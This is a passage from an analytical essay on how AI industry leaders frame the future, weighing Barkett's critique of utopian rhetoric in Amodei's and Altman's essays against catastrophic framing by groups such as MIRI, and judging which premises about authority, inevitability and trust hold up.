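*The Compulsory Imaginary* is mainly about this premise. Barkett compared Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words that appeared a few weeks before it, in September 2024. He chose them because the two men run rival companies and have different views of risk, so they have reasons to sound different. He found the same four moves in both essays:

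- **Disowning prophecy and then prophesying.** Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the defeat of most diseases.
- **Making AI the next step in history.** Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age".
- **Admitting risks without letting them change the forecast.** Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, then says the benefits are too large to pass up.
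- **Making the company seem necessary.** Neither man discusses investors or competitors, but each describes a future that readers will assume only companies like his can build.

Barkett concludes that leaders in this position are drawn to this way of writing whatever their personal views, and that it helps give them authority over AI that no voter granted. He wants public forums where companies have to present their interests as commercial, and where people can name the alternatives.

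Two essays are too few to support this whole argument. Barkett acknowledges that he has no evidence about how readers responded, and that the two companies may partly have imitated each other. He also had no comparable company whose leader wrote differently. Some of his categories are hard to escape, because he classes writers who make bold predictions without expressing doubts as prophets, and says those who admit doubts are disowning prophecy while still practising it. Barkett responds by asking whether the doubts limit what the writer predicts. By that test Amodei does better than Barkett allows, since he lists five things that would slow AI down and settles on a tenfold rather than a hundredfold acceleration of biology.

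A simpler explanation of the companies' authority is that they have the computers, the researchers and the money. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have great influence over AI, yet Pérez-Urbina was surprised to find that neither had published anything long enough for his study. They describe the future in interviews and social media posts instead. The histories offer clearer evidence that describing the future is not enough to gain authority without some power to begin with. Gerard O'Neill and Howard Scott described whole future societies in detail, and neither gained authority over anything much larger than his own organisation.

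Utopian framing may add to the power that people already have. When a legislature wants to know what AI will do in ten years, it is likely to ask people who both build AI and write about it. If they then help write the rules, their picture of the future determines which problems the rules address. This part of the argument is plausible even if the TESCREAL critique is wrong in its broader claim that such pictures descend from eugenics.

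### Does catastrophic framing share the same faults?

Some critics think utopian visions resemble warnings of extinction, which also describe an extreme future. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that utopians and pessimists both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared Andreessen's manifesto with texts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and from Timnit Gebru's DAIR, which studies present harms. They argue that all three camps present AI's path as largely fixed, including some critics of present harms who think the harms are too entrenched for regulation to help.

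That is only partly true of MIRI. It holds that disaster is almost certain *if* somebody builds a superintelligence, but it also asks governments to agree not to build one. Its warning makes the choice of whether to build clear to everybody, but it obscures other choices, such as how to build more safely, because MIRI treats them as hopeless.

Enormous stakes distort judgement as badly in this direction. If 10²³ lives depend on avoiding extinction, then a measure that lowers the risk by one part in a trillion is worth:

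**10²³ ÷ 10¹² = 10¹¹, or 100 billion lives**

That is more than ten times the number of people now alive, so it would seem to justify almost any ban or any amount of surveillance. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, or show afterwards that the ban or surveillance had achieved it. Careful steering requires being able to correct mistakes, and a government that reasoned this way would find it hard to repeal anything.

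People who warn of AI catastrophe could lose public trust through false alarms, as promoters could through broken promises, but there is no good evidence of either yet. A more immediate difficulty is that their warnings may not mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which extinction was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most mobilising themes. If warnings of extinction move few people, they are unlikely to distract many from present harms.

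The premise about authority applies to people who warn of catastrophe as well as to those who promise utopia. Someone who persuades a government that AI could end the world becomes an obvious person to consult about preventing it, and Oldenburg and Papyshev find that those who give such warnings tend to favour centralised control. Anthropic's leaders both warn of AI's dangers and describe a paradise, and they also sell the product.

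### Which premises survive

The premise about inevitability holds up best, but it counts against claims of inevitability, not against hope. Pérez-Urbina's own classification of Amodei's essay shows that a writer can be hopeful without claiming that the outcome is inevitable. The premise about enormous benefits holds up as a warning about incomplete comparisons. A large promise misleads people who compare acting now with never acting, or who consider the harm of delay but not of haste. It misleads them much less once they also consider waiting.

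Little evidence suggests that thinking about distant futures makes individuals care less about present harms, and whether it has that effect on budgets and regulators is an open question. The premise about trust is unproven for AI and fits the history of atomic power poorly. The premise about authority probably holds for people who already control the technology, so it is a greater concern with today's AI companies than it would have been with the L5 Society.

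Technologists can still describe good futures, but this argument suggests they should also explain what those futures depend on. Amodei, for example, could add to his forecast for medicine a list of the decisions that would prevent it, the people who will make those decisions, and what his company stands to earn if they go his way.
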